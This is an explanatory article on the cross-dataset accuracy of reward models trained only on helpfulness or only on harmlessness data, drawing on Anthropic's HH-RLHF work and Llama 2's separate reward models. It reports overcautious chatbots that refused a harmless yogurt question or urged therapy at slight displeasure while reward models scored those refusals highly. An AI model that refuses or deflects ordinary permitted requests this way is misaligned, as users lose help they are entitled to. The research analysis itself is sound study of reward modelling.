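# Cross-dataset accuracy of reward models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness comparisons

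## Reward models, the two kinds of comparison, and accuracy on the other dataset

A reward model is a language model trained to score responses so that, of two responses, the one people prefer gets the higher score. Chatbot developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Errors in the reward model therefore tend to reappear in the chatbot.

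People may prefer one response over another because it is more helpful or because it is less harmful. The AI company Anthropic collected a separate set of human judgments for each reason, trained reward models on only one set, and tested them on the other. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that these models did much worse than random guessing. Later experiments with other models and data found accuracies from near zero to well above chance.

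### How a reward model learns from pairs

Each training example is a comparison, which consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person preferred. To build the reward model, the developer adds a small output layer to a pretrained language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, r(x, y), which is the score of response y to prompt x. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most common design.

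Scores become predictions through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It assigns every item a positive strength p, and the first item beats the second with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Training then minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the person's choice, averaged over all the pairs. Anthropic's earlier paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) writes the loss for a single pair as log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)). Anthropic's papers use the term "preference model" where most others use "reward model".

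Suppose a user asks how to keep a pot of basil alive on a windowsill. One response advises watering when the top of the soil feels dry and pinching off the flowers. The other says that plants need care. A person picks the first. If the model currently scores the first response 1.2 and the second 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Each training step changes the model's weights to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's. A pair in the wrong order influences this change more than a pair in the right order, in a ratio of 0.69 to 0.31 in this example.

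The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the result. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the data don't determine whether responses about basil should score higher on average than responses about tax returns. The label also doesn't record why the person preferred a response. They may have liked the watering advice because it was correct or because it was longer, and the loss falls either way as long as the score tracks something that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. This matters when the same model has to score a very different kind of response.

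### Accuracy and chance level

To test a reward model, the experimenter takes comparisons kept out of the training data, scores both responses in each, and counts the pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward-model quality, and *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, both define accuracy this way. The count ignores the size of the gap, so a pair in which the preferred response scores 0.01 higher counts as much as one in which it scores 5 higher.

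A helpful-only model was trained on helpfulness comparisons but not harmlessness comparisons. A harmless-only model is the reverse, and a mixed model was trained on both. In-domain accuracy is a model's accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind it was trained on. Cross-dataset accuracy is its accuracy on the other kind, such as a helpful-only model's accuracy on harmlessness comparisons.

Chance level for two responses is 50%. Over 100 pairs, then:

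- At 75%, the model gives the higher score to the preferred response in 75 pairs and to the rejected one in 25.
- At 50%, it splits the pairs evenly, and a coin would have done as well.
- At 25%, it gives the higher score to the rejected response in 75 pairs out of 100. Its scores carry as much information about the labels as those of the model at 75%, but with the sign reversed: multiply every score by −1 and the accuracy becomes 75%.

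On a small test, a reward model's score can differ from 50% by luck. Random guessing on 100 pairs would get between about 40 and 60 right 95% of the time, so a score of 45% on a test of that size is very little evidence of below-chance accuracy, while 25% is strong evidence. With 2,000 pairs the range narrows to roughly 48% to 52%, or somewhat wider if many of the pairs come from the same conversations.

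*RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly compares one correct response with three wrong ones, and the model must score the correct one above all three, so chance accuracy is 25%. On a test with two responses, 25% would mean that the model preferred the wrong response three times out of four. With four responses, an accuracy near zero does not show that the model ranked the correct response last, because it fails an item if any wrong response scores higher than the correct one.

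100% accuracy isn't a realistic standard either, because the labels are noisy. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's paid workers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. Their final mixed model reached 74% on held-out pairs from the first round of data collection and 67% on pairs from the last, when the responses were better and harder to tell apart. An in-domain accuracy in the low seventies is therefore ordinary on these data, and a model that falls from there to 50% is ranking responses no better than chance.

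### How Anthropic collected its comparisons

Anthropic hired crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to hold open-ended written conversations with its language models. At each turn the worker saw two candidate responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

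For the helpfulness data, workers asked for advice, information or help with a task, and chose the more helpful and honest response. The basil question above would fit here, with the watering advice as the preferred response.

For the harmlessness data, workers wrote red-team prompts, which are messages meant to provoke a harmful response, and then chose the *more* harmful of two responses. In an invented example, a worker asks for a message that will make a roommate feel stupid for losing at chess. One response is a cutting taunt, and the other suggests congratulating the roommate on a close game. The worker chooses the taunt. Before training, the developers reverse that choice, labeling the friendly suggestion as preferred and the taunt as rejected. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting reward model as one that gives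 lower scores to more harmful responses.

Anthropic used this procedure for practical reasons. Ganguli and colleagues explain that showing two responses and keeping the worse one gave workers two chances per turn to find a failure. Anthropic had also tried asking workers to provoke harm while selecting the *least* harmful response, but some got confused and mislabelled the pairs.

Having workers pick the worse response in red-team conversations also made those conversations get worse as they went on, whereas helpfulness conversations tend to improve because each turn builds on the better response. The reward model takes the whole conversation so far as its prompt. By the third or fourth turn of a red-team conversation, that prompt often includes misbehavior by the assistant, which would seldom appear in the training data of a helpful-only model. Bai and colleagues came to think that the choice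 had made it harder to train a chatbot that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers pick the better response instead.

Anthropic didn't define "helpful" or "harmful" for its workers and left them to use their own judgment. Most of that judgment came from relatively few people, since about 50 of the 324 workers on the red-team project produced about 80% of the attacks. The helpfulness instructions did tell workers that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. So the helpfulness labels were not meant to reward compliance with every request, though the instructions don't show how often inappropriate requests came up in the helpfulness conversations.

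The data came in three rounds, as the company put successively better models in front of the workers.

| Round | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model of 52 billion parameters, trained to imitate a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several candidates (usually 16), as ranked by an earlier reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
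| Online | Chatbots trained by reinforcement learning and updated roughly every week | 22,000 | none |

The table lists a total of 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The base round is close to evenly split between the two, but the later rounds are almost entirely helpfulness data. Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons therefore come from the weakest of the models Anthropic used, and their quality is lower as a result.

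Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the published data and read about 4,200 of the responses marked as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or misunderstood it. The remaining 43.7% were still harmful, and were marked as less harmful only because the alternative was worse.

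In many harmlessness comparisons, the "less harmful" response is simply useless, and few comparisons pair a thoughtful refusal with a dangerous answer. A helpful-only model that scores the useless response lower is behaving as trained. The two labels conflict in these pairs partly because Anthropic's early models were clumsy. A better model could have offered the workers a harmless response that was also of some use.

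Anthropic released both sets, and researchers usually call the combined dataset HH-RLHF. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) report that, as of October 2026, people downloaded it more than 28,000 times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They also report more than 501 publicly available reward models trained on it. Two years earlier, Chehbouni and colleagues had counted more than 200 models of all kinds that used the dataset. Quirks in how a few hundred people labelled conversations in the early 2020s therefore still affect current experiments.

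### Opposed values or unfamiliar prompts

Suppose a helpful-only model scores the chess taunt above the friendly message. One explanation is that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict here. The user asked for a taunt, so the same qualities that make the taunt helpful also make it harmful. If most harmlessness comparisons are like this, low cross-dataset accuracy reflects a conflict between the two values, and more data would not remove it.

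The other explanation is that the model has learned nothing about prompts of this kind. It was trained on questions like the one about basil, where doing what the user asks is nearly always right, and it applies the same rule to a request where the rule fails. A person with consistent values might answer the plant question and decline to write the taunt, but the model can't do both because no comparison in its training showed how to tell the two kinds of request apart.

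Anthropic's data make this second explanation plausible. When Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the conversations by topic, they found only one topic in both parts, which was generic talk addressed to an assistant. The helpfulness conversations covered topics such as cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness conversations covered digital piracy, relationships and alcohol.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trained chatbots to balance several goals, using a reward model for harmlessness on HH-RLHF prompts. When the training put heavy weight on harmlessness, the chatbots refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt, and the reward model scored the refusals highly. A second reward model, which had not been used in the training, penalised the same refusals. The problem did not arise on another dataset, BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusal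 is correct. Harmlessness does not require refusing a question about yogurt. The reward model had probably learned to favour refusals from prompts where they usually win the comparison, and it continued to score them highly when there was nothing to refuse.

An accuracy below 50% does not show whether the model lacked experience with the other kind of comparison or the values behind the two sets of labels conflict. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score near 50%, but one that applies a learned rule to prompts where that rule favors the wrong response can score far lower, even if the values are compatible. Training a model on both kinds of comparison can help distinguish the explanations. If the problem was only lack of experience, the mixed model should be nearly as accurate on each kind as the model trained only on that kind. If the values conflict even when the model can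 tell the two kinds of prompt apart, improving accuracy on one kind should keep reducing accuracy on the other.

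## Anthropic's 2022 experiment: varying the share of each kind of data

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, varying the proportions in steps from all of one kind to all of the other, and tested every model on both kinds. The below-chance accuracies come from the models trained on only one kind. The results for the mixtures show how quickly accuracy improved as the missing kind was added, and which models lost accuracy as the proportions changed.

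### Eleven mixtures at seven sizes

The experiment drew on the first two rounds of Anthropic's data, which held 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. A model trained on everything of the first kind would have seen more than twice as many examples as a model trained on everything of the second, and quantity alone might then explain a difference between them. Bai and colleagues therefore fixed every training set at 42,000 comparisons, which is how many harmlessness comparisons they had to work with. (The figure is probably the 44,000 less the 5% that the team usually kept back for testing.)

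The share of helpfulness comparisons in the training data ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. At 90%, the data contained 37,800 helpfulness comparisons and 4,200 harmlessness comparisons. The team trained a reward model on each of the eleven mixtures at seven model sizes, for a total of 77 reward models. The sizes ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each roughly four times the one below.

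Every model had already gone through two stages of training before this one. It had learned to predict text, and had then trained on millions of comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, in which, for example, an answer with many upvotes beat an answer with few. "Helpful-only" and "harmless-only" describe only the third and last stage. The second stage should have given the harmless-only models a head start on helpfulness, since people on Stack Exchange tend to upvote answers that solve the problem, but one pass through 42,000 harmlessness comparisons outweighed whatever they had learned there.

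### Below chance in both directions

Bai and colleagues report that models trained on only one kind of comparison performed "significantly worse than chance" on the other kind. Helpful-only models usually scored the more harmful response higher, and harmless-only models usually scored the less helpful response higher. The paper plots these accuracies as curves without stating percentages, so its text gives the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

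Luck is not a plausible explanation, since the usual 5% test portion comes to about 4,800 helpfulness comparisons and 2,200 harmlessness comparisons.

The paper does allow an estimate of how well the helpful-only models did on their own kind of data. From models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the team derived a rough formula for in-domain accuracy, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training comparisons:

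accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

For the largest model and 42,000 comparisons, this gives an accuracy of about 71% on helpfulness pairs, but the same model put more than half of the harmlessness pairs in the wrong order.

Accuracies this low suggest that the pure models carried over a rule from their training that favoured the worse response on the other kind of data. The harmless-only models may have learned to favour whichever response engages less, which would have worked in training because the winning response was so often evasive or confused. Given the question about the basil plant, such a model would prefer the remark that plants need care to the advice about watering.

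### What the first few thousand comparisons changed

Bai and colleagues summarised each mixture by averaging the model's accuracy on the two test sets. For example, a model that scored 71% on one and 30% on the other (the 30% is invented) would average 50.5%, while a model that scored 70% on both would average 70%.

The mixture affected this average differently in large and small models. In large models, the average rose steeply as the mixture moved away from either extreme, then stayed nearly flat across the middle. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from leaving out one kind of data altogether, and the exact share mattered little once the training set held a modest share of each. In small models, the average climbed more gradually to a distinct peak in the middle, so they needed a balanced mixture to do their best.

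The team also plotted accuracy on each test set separately, dividing each model's accuracy by the best that any model of its size had reached. On this scale too, the accuracy of larger models changed less as the mixture changed. This suggests that their average accuracy did not stay flat merely because gains on one test set cancelled losses on the other. Larger models were also more accurate on both kinds of comparison at once.

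If its logarithms are natural, the formula for helpfulness accuracy predicts a loss of about 1 point when the number of helpfulness comparisons is halved, and about 3.5 points when it falls to a tenth, as from 42,000 to 4,200. (With base-10 logarithms the losses would be smaller.) But removing the remaining 4,200 comparisons sent even the largest model below chance. An ordinary shortage of examples would not have such an abrupt effect, so the last few thousand comparisons must have taught the model something that the harmlessness data could not, most likely that a different rule applies to ordinary questions.

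The large models' results roughly fit the explanation that models trained on only one kind of comparison merely lacked experience with the other. The small models behaved more as if the two kinds of data were competing, since moving away from the balanced mixture in either direction lowered their average accuracy. The two kinds of data therefore seem to conflict much more for a model with 13 million parameters than for one with 52 billion.

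### Changing the weights instead of the data

Changing the mixture has one drawback as a test of conflict. Because the total stays at 42,000, every harmlessness comparison that goes in pushes a helpfulness comparison out, and a fall in helpfulness accuracy may partly reflect the missing examples. Bai and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this. They kept the data and multiplied the loss on harmlessness comparisons by a weight λ:

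total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

With λ = 1, every comparison counts the same. With λ = 10, a mistake on a harmlessness comparison has ten times as much influence on the updates to the model's parameters as an equal mistake on a helpfulness comparison. The team tried λ values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

Going from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the paper also describes the 7.4% drop as a 7.4% rise in the error rate, and both can be true only if they are measured in points. The drop is large for the smallest model, because its accuracy on these noisy labels could not have been far above 70% to begin with. The largest model's drop is about what the formula would predict from removing between half and two thirds of its helpfulness data.

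Average accuracy over the two test sets was higher at a weight of 2 or 3 than at 1. With 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, harmlessness carries about 31% of the total weight at λ = 1, 48% at λ = 2, 58% at λ = 3 and 82% at λ = 10. The best settings are the ones nearest to an even split, which may explain their higher accuracy and agrees with the peak in the middle of the small models' curves.

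Some of the accuracy lost at λ = 10 may come from the training procedure rather than from conflict between the labels. A model that sees the data only once, with most of the weight on harmlessness, has less opportunity to learn about helpfulness even if the two are compatible. But large models lost far less accuracy than small ones trained under the same weights, so size evidently made it easier to satisfy both sets of labels.

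### Opposed objectives, or prompts sorted first

Bai and colleagues offered two ideas about these results. One is that helpfulness and harmlessness are partially anti-correlated, meaning that a response that scores higher on one tends to score lower on the other. They expected some opposition because harmlessness often limits helpfulness, and they took the below-chance accuracies as evidence of it.

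The researchers also proposed, as a tentative way of thinking about the models, that a model trained on both kinds of data may first identify the kind of prompt and then score the responses by the rule for that kind. They suggested that larger models might do better because they are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

A simple formula makes the idea concrete. Let h measure how fully a response does what the user asked, and let c be the model's estimate of the probability that the prompt is a red-team prompt. Suppose the model computes

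score = (1 − 2c) × h

Suppose the taunt about chess has h = 2 and the suggestion to congratulate the roommate has h = 0.5. If c = 0, the scores are 2 and 0.5, so the taunt ranks higher. If c = 0.9, the multiplier is −0.8 and the scores become −1.6 and −0.4, so the suggestion ranks higher. If c = 0.5, both scores are zero and neither ranks higher. A helpful-only model scores responses as though c were always 0, since nothing in its training taught it otherwise, and a harmless-only model scores them as though c were always 1.

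The formula oversimplifies, since real harmlessness is not just the reverse of doing what the user asks. But it shows that a mixed model can lose little accuracy even when the labels are strongly opposed, provided that it can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Suppose that ranking responses by h alone gets 70% of helpfulness pairs right but only 30% of harmlessness pairs, so the labels are strongly opposed. A model that always recognised the kind of prompt would still get 70% on both test sets, and one that mistook a tenth of the prompts would get 66%.

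The formula also reproduces the general pattern of the sweep. Models trained on only one kind of data score below chance on the other. Adding a small amount of the other kind restores most of the lost accuracy, because the model has to learn when to change the sign and can reuse much of what it has already learned about responses. Models that are poor at recognising prompts lose accuracy on both kinds. This doesn't prove that the models worked this way, since a model that learned two unrelated scoring rules would produce a similar pattern.

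### How easily a model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart

Another experiment in the same paper is relevant to whether such sorting is feasible. Bai and colleagues tested whether a system could reject harmful requests by detecting that they were unusual, without being given any examples of them beforehand.

They fed prompts to a language model and recorded its activations, the long list of numbers that one of its layers produces for each prompt. From the helpfulness prompts they computed the average list, μ, and a matrix, Σ, describing how the numbers vary together. For a new prompt with activations v, they then calculated the Mahalanobis distance,

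(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

which is large when v differs from the average in ways that helpfulness prompts seldom do. Their final measure subtracted a second distance that ignores how the numbers vary together, and this separated the prompts better than the plain version in every layer of every model they tried.

Anthropic scored the method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmlessness prompt lies farther from the average than a randomly chosen helpfulness prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was about 0.85, from the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, and larger models generally did better.

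The team trained a simple linear classifier on the same activations with only ten harmful prompts, copied many times to balance the helpfulness prompts. This raised the largest model's AUROC to 0.94. The smallest model, with 13 million parameters, reached 0.86, about the same as the largest model with no harmful examples.

These numbers make the sorting idea more credible. Ten examples were enough to separate the prompts well, and even the most lopsided mixture in the sweep contained 4,200 comparisons of the rarer kind. Larger models separated the prompts better and also lost less accuracy from mixing.

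These results are still indirect evidence. The activations came from language models, so the experiment shows that the information is available, but not whether a reward model uses it. The smallest model's result also raises a difficulty, because it reached 0.86 with ten examples and should do better with thousands, yet it was still more sensitive to changes in the mixture. Recognising the prompt may not have been its main problem. It may have lacked the capacity to hold two good scoring rules at once.

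In 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova studied much smaller reward models and found that about half of the neurons they linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were linked to both. When they copied activations from helpful-only and harmless-only models into those shared neurons in a mixed model, the two sets of activations tended to push it in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks. A model that cleanly sorted its prompts and kept a separate rule for each kind would not need to share so many neurons.

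The classifier may also have relied only on the differing topics of the two sets of prompts, or on the assistant's earlier misbehaviour in the red-team conversations. A model could separate the prompts this way while learning little about which requests are harmful. It would then do well on both of Anthropic's test sets but misjudge a polite request for something dangerous or an innocent question about a drug overdose.

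Two tests with outside material suggest that the mixed models learned more than this. The first used Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a few thousand conversations from another project in which each chatbot response is labeled harmful or harmless. Bai and colleagues found that their mixed models gave clearly lower scores to the harmful responses. The responses came from different conversations, however, so scoring everything lower in hostile conversations would contribute to the same result. The second test is more persuasive on this point because it used paired responses, which Anthropic had written earlier to probe helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The mixed model picked the better response 86% of the time, against a reported human average of 75%. In its most confident mistakes, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

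### Summaries mixed without a cost

Bai and colleagues tested whether any two datasets would interfere with each other when one model has to learn both. They added a third dataset, from an earlier project in which people chose the better of two summaries of the same text. They rewrote each item as a conversation in which a user asks for a summary of an article and the assistant supplies it. They then trained models on the summary data alone, on the helpfulness and harmlessness data together, and on all three.

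Large models trained on all the kinds of data did as well on each test as models trained only on the matching kind. Anthropic concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is relatively unusual, and that learning a specialised skill need not interfere with either.

The result rules out the simplest alternative, that mixing datasets in itself lowers accuracy. It can't separate the remaining explanations, because the summaries differ from the harmlessness data in two ways. A good summary and a helpful answer have much in common, so their labels seldom conflict. Every summary request also began with the same sentence, so if a model sorts prompts before scoring, it could easily have recognised these and scored them correctly even if the labels had conflicted. A better control would have used a dataset that is as hard to tell from the helpfulness data as the red-team prompts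 are, but whose labels agree with helpfulness.

Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data did affect calibration and scaling. Models trained on helpfulness alone were very well calibrated: when the gap between two scores implied a 75% chance that people would prefer the first response, people preferred it about 75% of the time. The mixed models were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right more often than the gaps between their scores implied. Their accuracy also improved less regularly with model size and amount of data. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably because the red-team data come from a distinct distribution. That explanation is at least as consistent with the prompts being unfamiliar as with helpfulness and harmlessness being opposed values.

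### No examples of a good answer to a bad request

The below-chance accuracies may not measure only opposition between helpfulness and harmlessness, because they may also reflect how the harmlessness data was collected. Bai and colleagues wrote that workers picked the more harmful response at each turn, so models could learn from the data what to avoid but not how best to respond. After the first turn of a conversation, the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like.

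The team would have liked a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". Such a reply is harmless, but it also has much of what people reward in a helpful answer, since it addresses what the user said and gives reasons. If the harmlessness data had contained many pairs in which a reply like this beat a flat refusal, a reward model trained only on that data might have learned to score engaged and informative responses higher. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons would presumably have been better, without any change in what people value.

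A chatbot can get a very good harmlessness score just by learning when to answer "I can't answer that". The team saw this effect in chatbots they trained earlier in the project, many of which recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. On red-team prompts, one such chatbot's scores were near the top of the range found in the harmlessness data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were well within the ordinary range. The team partly corrected this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training.

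Bai and colleagues attributed only part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to how they had collected the data. They expected some of it to be real, and thought that caution would continue to reduce performance slightly. They also reported that the conflict shrank as reward models grew, based on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

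## Llama 2's separate helpfulness and safety reward models

Bai and colleagues trained single reward models on both kinds of comparison and found that the large ones lost little accuracy as a result. For Llama 2, Meta's openly released family of language models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) instead trained separate Helpfulness and Safety reward models. They cited Anthropic's evidence that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off, and reasoned that one reward model might struggle to judge both. They tested each model on both kinds of comparison.

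Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models each scored above chance on the other's kind of comparison, with accuracies from 55.4% to 71.0%. Each had trained on some comparisons of that kind, so these figures don't contradict the below-chance results Anthropic found for models trained on only one kind.

### What each model trained on

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw responses from two versions of the chatbot, and picked one. They also rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). For helpfulness comparisons, they judged how well a response met the request. For harmlessness comparisons, which Meta called safety comparisons, they wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe behaviour and picked the safer response, whereas Anthropic's workers had picked the more harmful one. Under Meta's guidelines, a good answer to a risky request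 should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and add further information if possible.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Another experiment in the paper used about 900,000 helpfulness samples and 100,000 safety samples, so safety comparisons probably made up around a tenth of the total.

Meta trained the Helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus an "equal parts" addition from its safety comparisons and public datasets. "Equal parts" may mean that the addition was as large as the helpfulness set, in which case it probably included tens of thousands of safety comparisons. Or it may mean that the safety comparisons and the public datasets contributed equally to an addition of unstated size. The public datasets included both Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so the training data probably included some of Anthropic's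 harmlessness comparisons.

Meta trained the Safety model on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness comparisons from Meta and public sources making up about 10% of the mixture. If Meta's safety set held 100,000 comparisons, that 10% would be roughly 16,000. In Anthropic's experiment, 4,200 comparisons of the missing kind were enough to greatly change the results of large models.

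The two models also differed in their training loss. For the Helpfulness model, Meta added a margin m, which is larger when the annotator's preference was stronger:

loss = log(1 + e^−(r_preferred − r_rejected − m))

The two answers about the basil plant have scores of 1.2 and 0.4. Adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta also added a second loss term that taught the Safety model to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, regardless of which response the annotator had preferred.

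Both reward models started from checkpoints of Meta's chat models, which Meta had trained on written examples of helpful answers and safe refusals. Each reward model may therefore have encoded some information about both helpfulness and safety before training on comparisons.

### Accuracy on Meta's and Anthropic's comparisons

Touvron and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Reward model | Meta Helpful | Meta Safety | Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Harmless |
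|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 74.7% |

The Helpfulness model was 1.7 points less accurate than the Safety model on Meta's safety comparisons, while the Safety model trailed by 7.0 points on Meta's helpfulness comparisons. The pattern was the same on Anthropic's data, with larger gaps of 3.7 points on harmlessness and 16.6 points on helpfulness.

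The smallest of these gaps, 1.7 points on the safety test, could be due to chance. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, 14,000 in total. If these divide between safety and helpfulness in the same proportion as the training data, the safety test has about 1,400 pairs, and 1.7 points is about 24 of them. The 7.0-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, since the helpfulness test would have more than 12,000 pairs.

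The training mixtures explain much of the asymmetry. The Helpfulness model was probably trained on a large share of the available safety comparisons, while the Safety model was trained on only a small sample of the helpfulness data. Meta's own tests are also hard. When Meta simply asked GPT-4, a much more capable general model, to choose the better answer, it got 58.1% on the safety pairs and 58.6% on the helpfulness pairs, not far above the Safety model's 56.2%.

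The Safety model was quite accurate at rating quality in some settings. It reached 71.7% on pairs of summaries, against 75.5% for the Helpfulness model, and 65.2% on a Stanford dataset built from Reddit votes, against 80.0%. Its accuracy was lowest on Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, possibly because it had learned from Anthropic's red-team conversations to favour evasive responses and partly did the same in ordinary conversations with the same format. This would have reduced its accuracy less on summaries, which look nothing like red-team conversations.

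### Clear preferences and close ones

The averages hide most of the difference between the models because they include many pairs that the annotators could hardly tell apart. As the chatbot improved from batch to batch, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as "negligibly better or unsure", and neither model did much better than chance on those pairs.

| Strength of preference | Meta Safety: Safety model | Meta Safety: Helpfulness model | Meta Helpful: Helpfulness model | Meta Helpful: Safety model |
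|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Better | 76.3% | 73.2% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 63.8% | 60.9% | 53.8% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% | 54.7% | 52.2% |

On the clearest pairs, the Safety model's disadvantage on helpfulness grows from 7.0 points to 16.1, and the Helpfulness model's disadvantage on safety grows from 1.7 points to 4.4. The 4.4-point gap means the Helpfulness model made about 1.8 times as many errors on the clearest safety pairs, getting 10.1% wrong compared with the Safety model's 5.7%. Meta considered accuracy on clear pairs the most important for improving the chatbot, and by that standard its Safety model was a meaningful improvement over the Helpfulness model on safety.

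The 89.9% also bears on whether the helpfulness and safety signals conflict. If the Helpfulness model had simply favoured whichever response did more of what the user asked, it should have done worst where the safety difference was plainest, but it got nine out of ten of those pairs right. Its safety training probably explains some of this. Another likely reason is that Meta's chatbot often wrote detailed safe responses that explained why a topic was sensitive and offered other useful help. Touvron and colleagues note that these were often more detailed than what the average annotator wrote. When the safer response is also the more informative one, a model trained mainly on helpfulness is less likely to get the pair wrong. Anthropic's team had wanted responses of this kind in its harmlessness data but had few of them.

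### Few safety comparisons set a safe response against an unsafe one

Annotators also labelled each response in the safety set as safe or unsafe. Sorting the pairs by these labels shows what the Safety model found easy:

| Type of pair | Share of the safety set | Safety model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response safe, other unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

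Weighting the three accuracies by these shares gives 64.7%, close to the Safety model's overall accuracy of 64.5%. Its modest average is therefore due to lower accuracy on the 82% of pairs in which the two responses have the same safety label.

When both responses are safe, the annotator's choice presumably depends on which one is clearer or answers the question more fully, or on some other quality besides safety. Meta found that including 10% helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on these pairs, which supports this explanation. Nearly half of the safety test may therefore measure something close to helpfulness, and a Helpfulness model should do reasonably well on that part even if the two values conflict elsewhere.

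The composition of the test set also limits how far below chance any model is likely to fall. A reward model that matched the Safety model on pairs with the same label but scored the unsafe response higher in every mixed pair would get 0% on 18% of the test and still have an overall accuracy of about 48%. That average alone would suggest that the model could barely distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, when it actually favored the unsafe response consistently. Detecting this pattern in Meta's data requires looking at the mixed pairs separately.

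Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that people should prefer the safer response. Such pairs would be the most direct evidence that people valued something else above safety. Because they were excluded, readers can't tell from the published accuracies how common they were.

### Where the two models disagree

In an appendix, Touvron and colleagues offer direct evidence of tension between helpfulness and safety. They converted each model's scores to numbers between 0 and 1 and plotted the two models' scores against each other for responses from the safety test. Some safe responses got a high safety score and a low helpfulness score, and some unsafe responses got the reverse.

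The Llama 2 paper also gives two examples. In the first, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works and how its masterminds set it up, and the chatbot explains. The Safety model scores the explanation 0.21 and the Helpfulness model scores it 0.98. In the second, a user asks how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and the chatbot refuses. The Safety model scores the refusal 0.95 and the Helpfulness model scores it 0.20.

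These examples were chosen to illustrate the conflict, so they don't show how often it occurs. The Ponzi answer resembles an encyclopedia entry and ends with a warning that such schemes are illegal, so the Safety model may have been too cautious. The refusal's low helpfulness score also doesn't establish that the Helpfulness model would have preferred instructions for cheating customers. That would require the model's score for such instructions in response to the same prompt.

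A different appendix table does compare responses to the same prompt. Meta tuned several versions of its chatbot on increasing amounts of safety data and asked each for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The version with 1% of the safety data wrote insults, which the Safety model scored 0.05 and the Helpfulness model 0.65. The version with all of the safety data declined and recommended gentler humour, which the Safety model scored 0.93 and the Helpfulness model 0.38. The two models would therefore rank these responses in opposite orders, much as one would expect with the taunt about chess.

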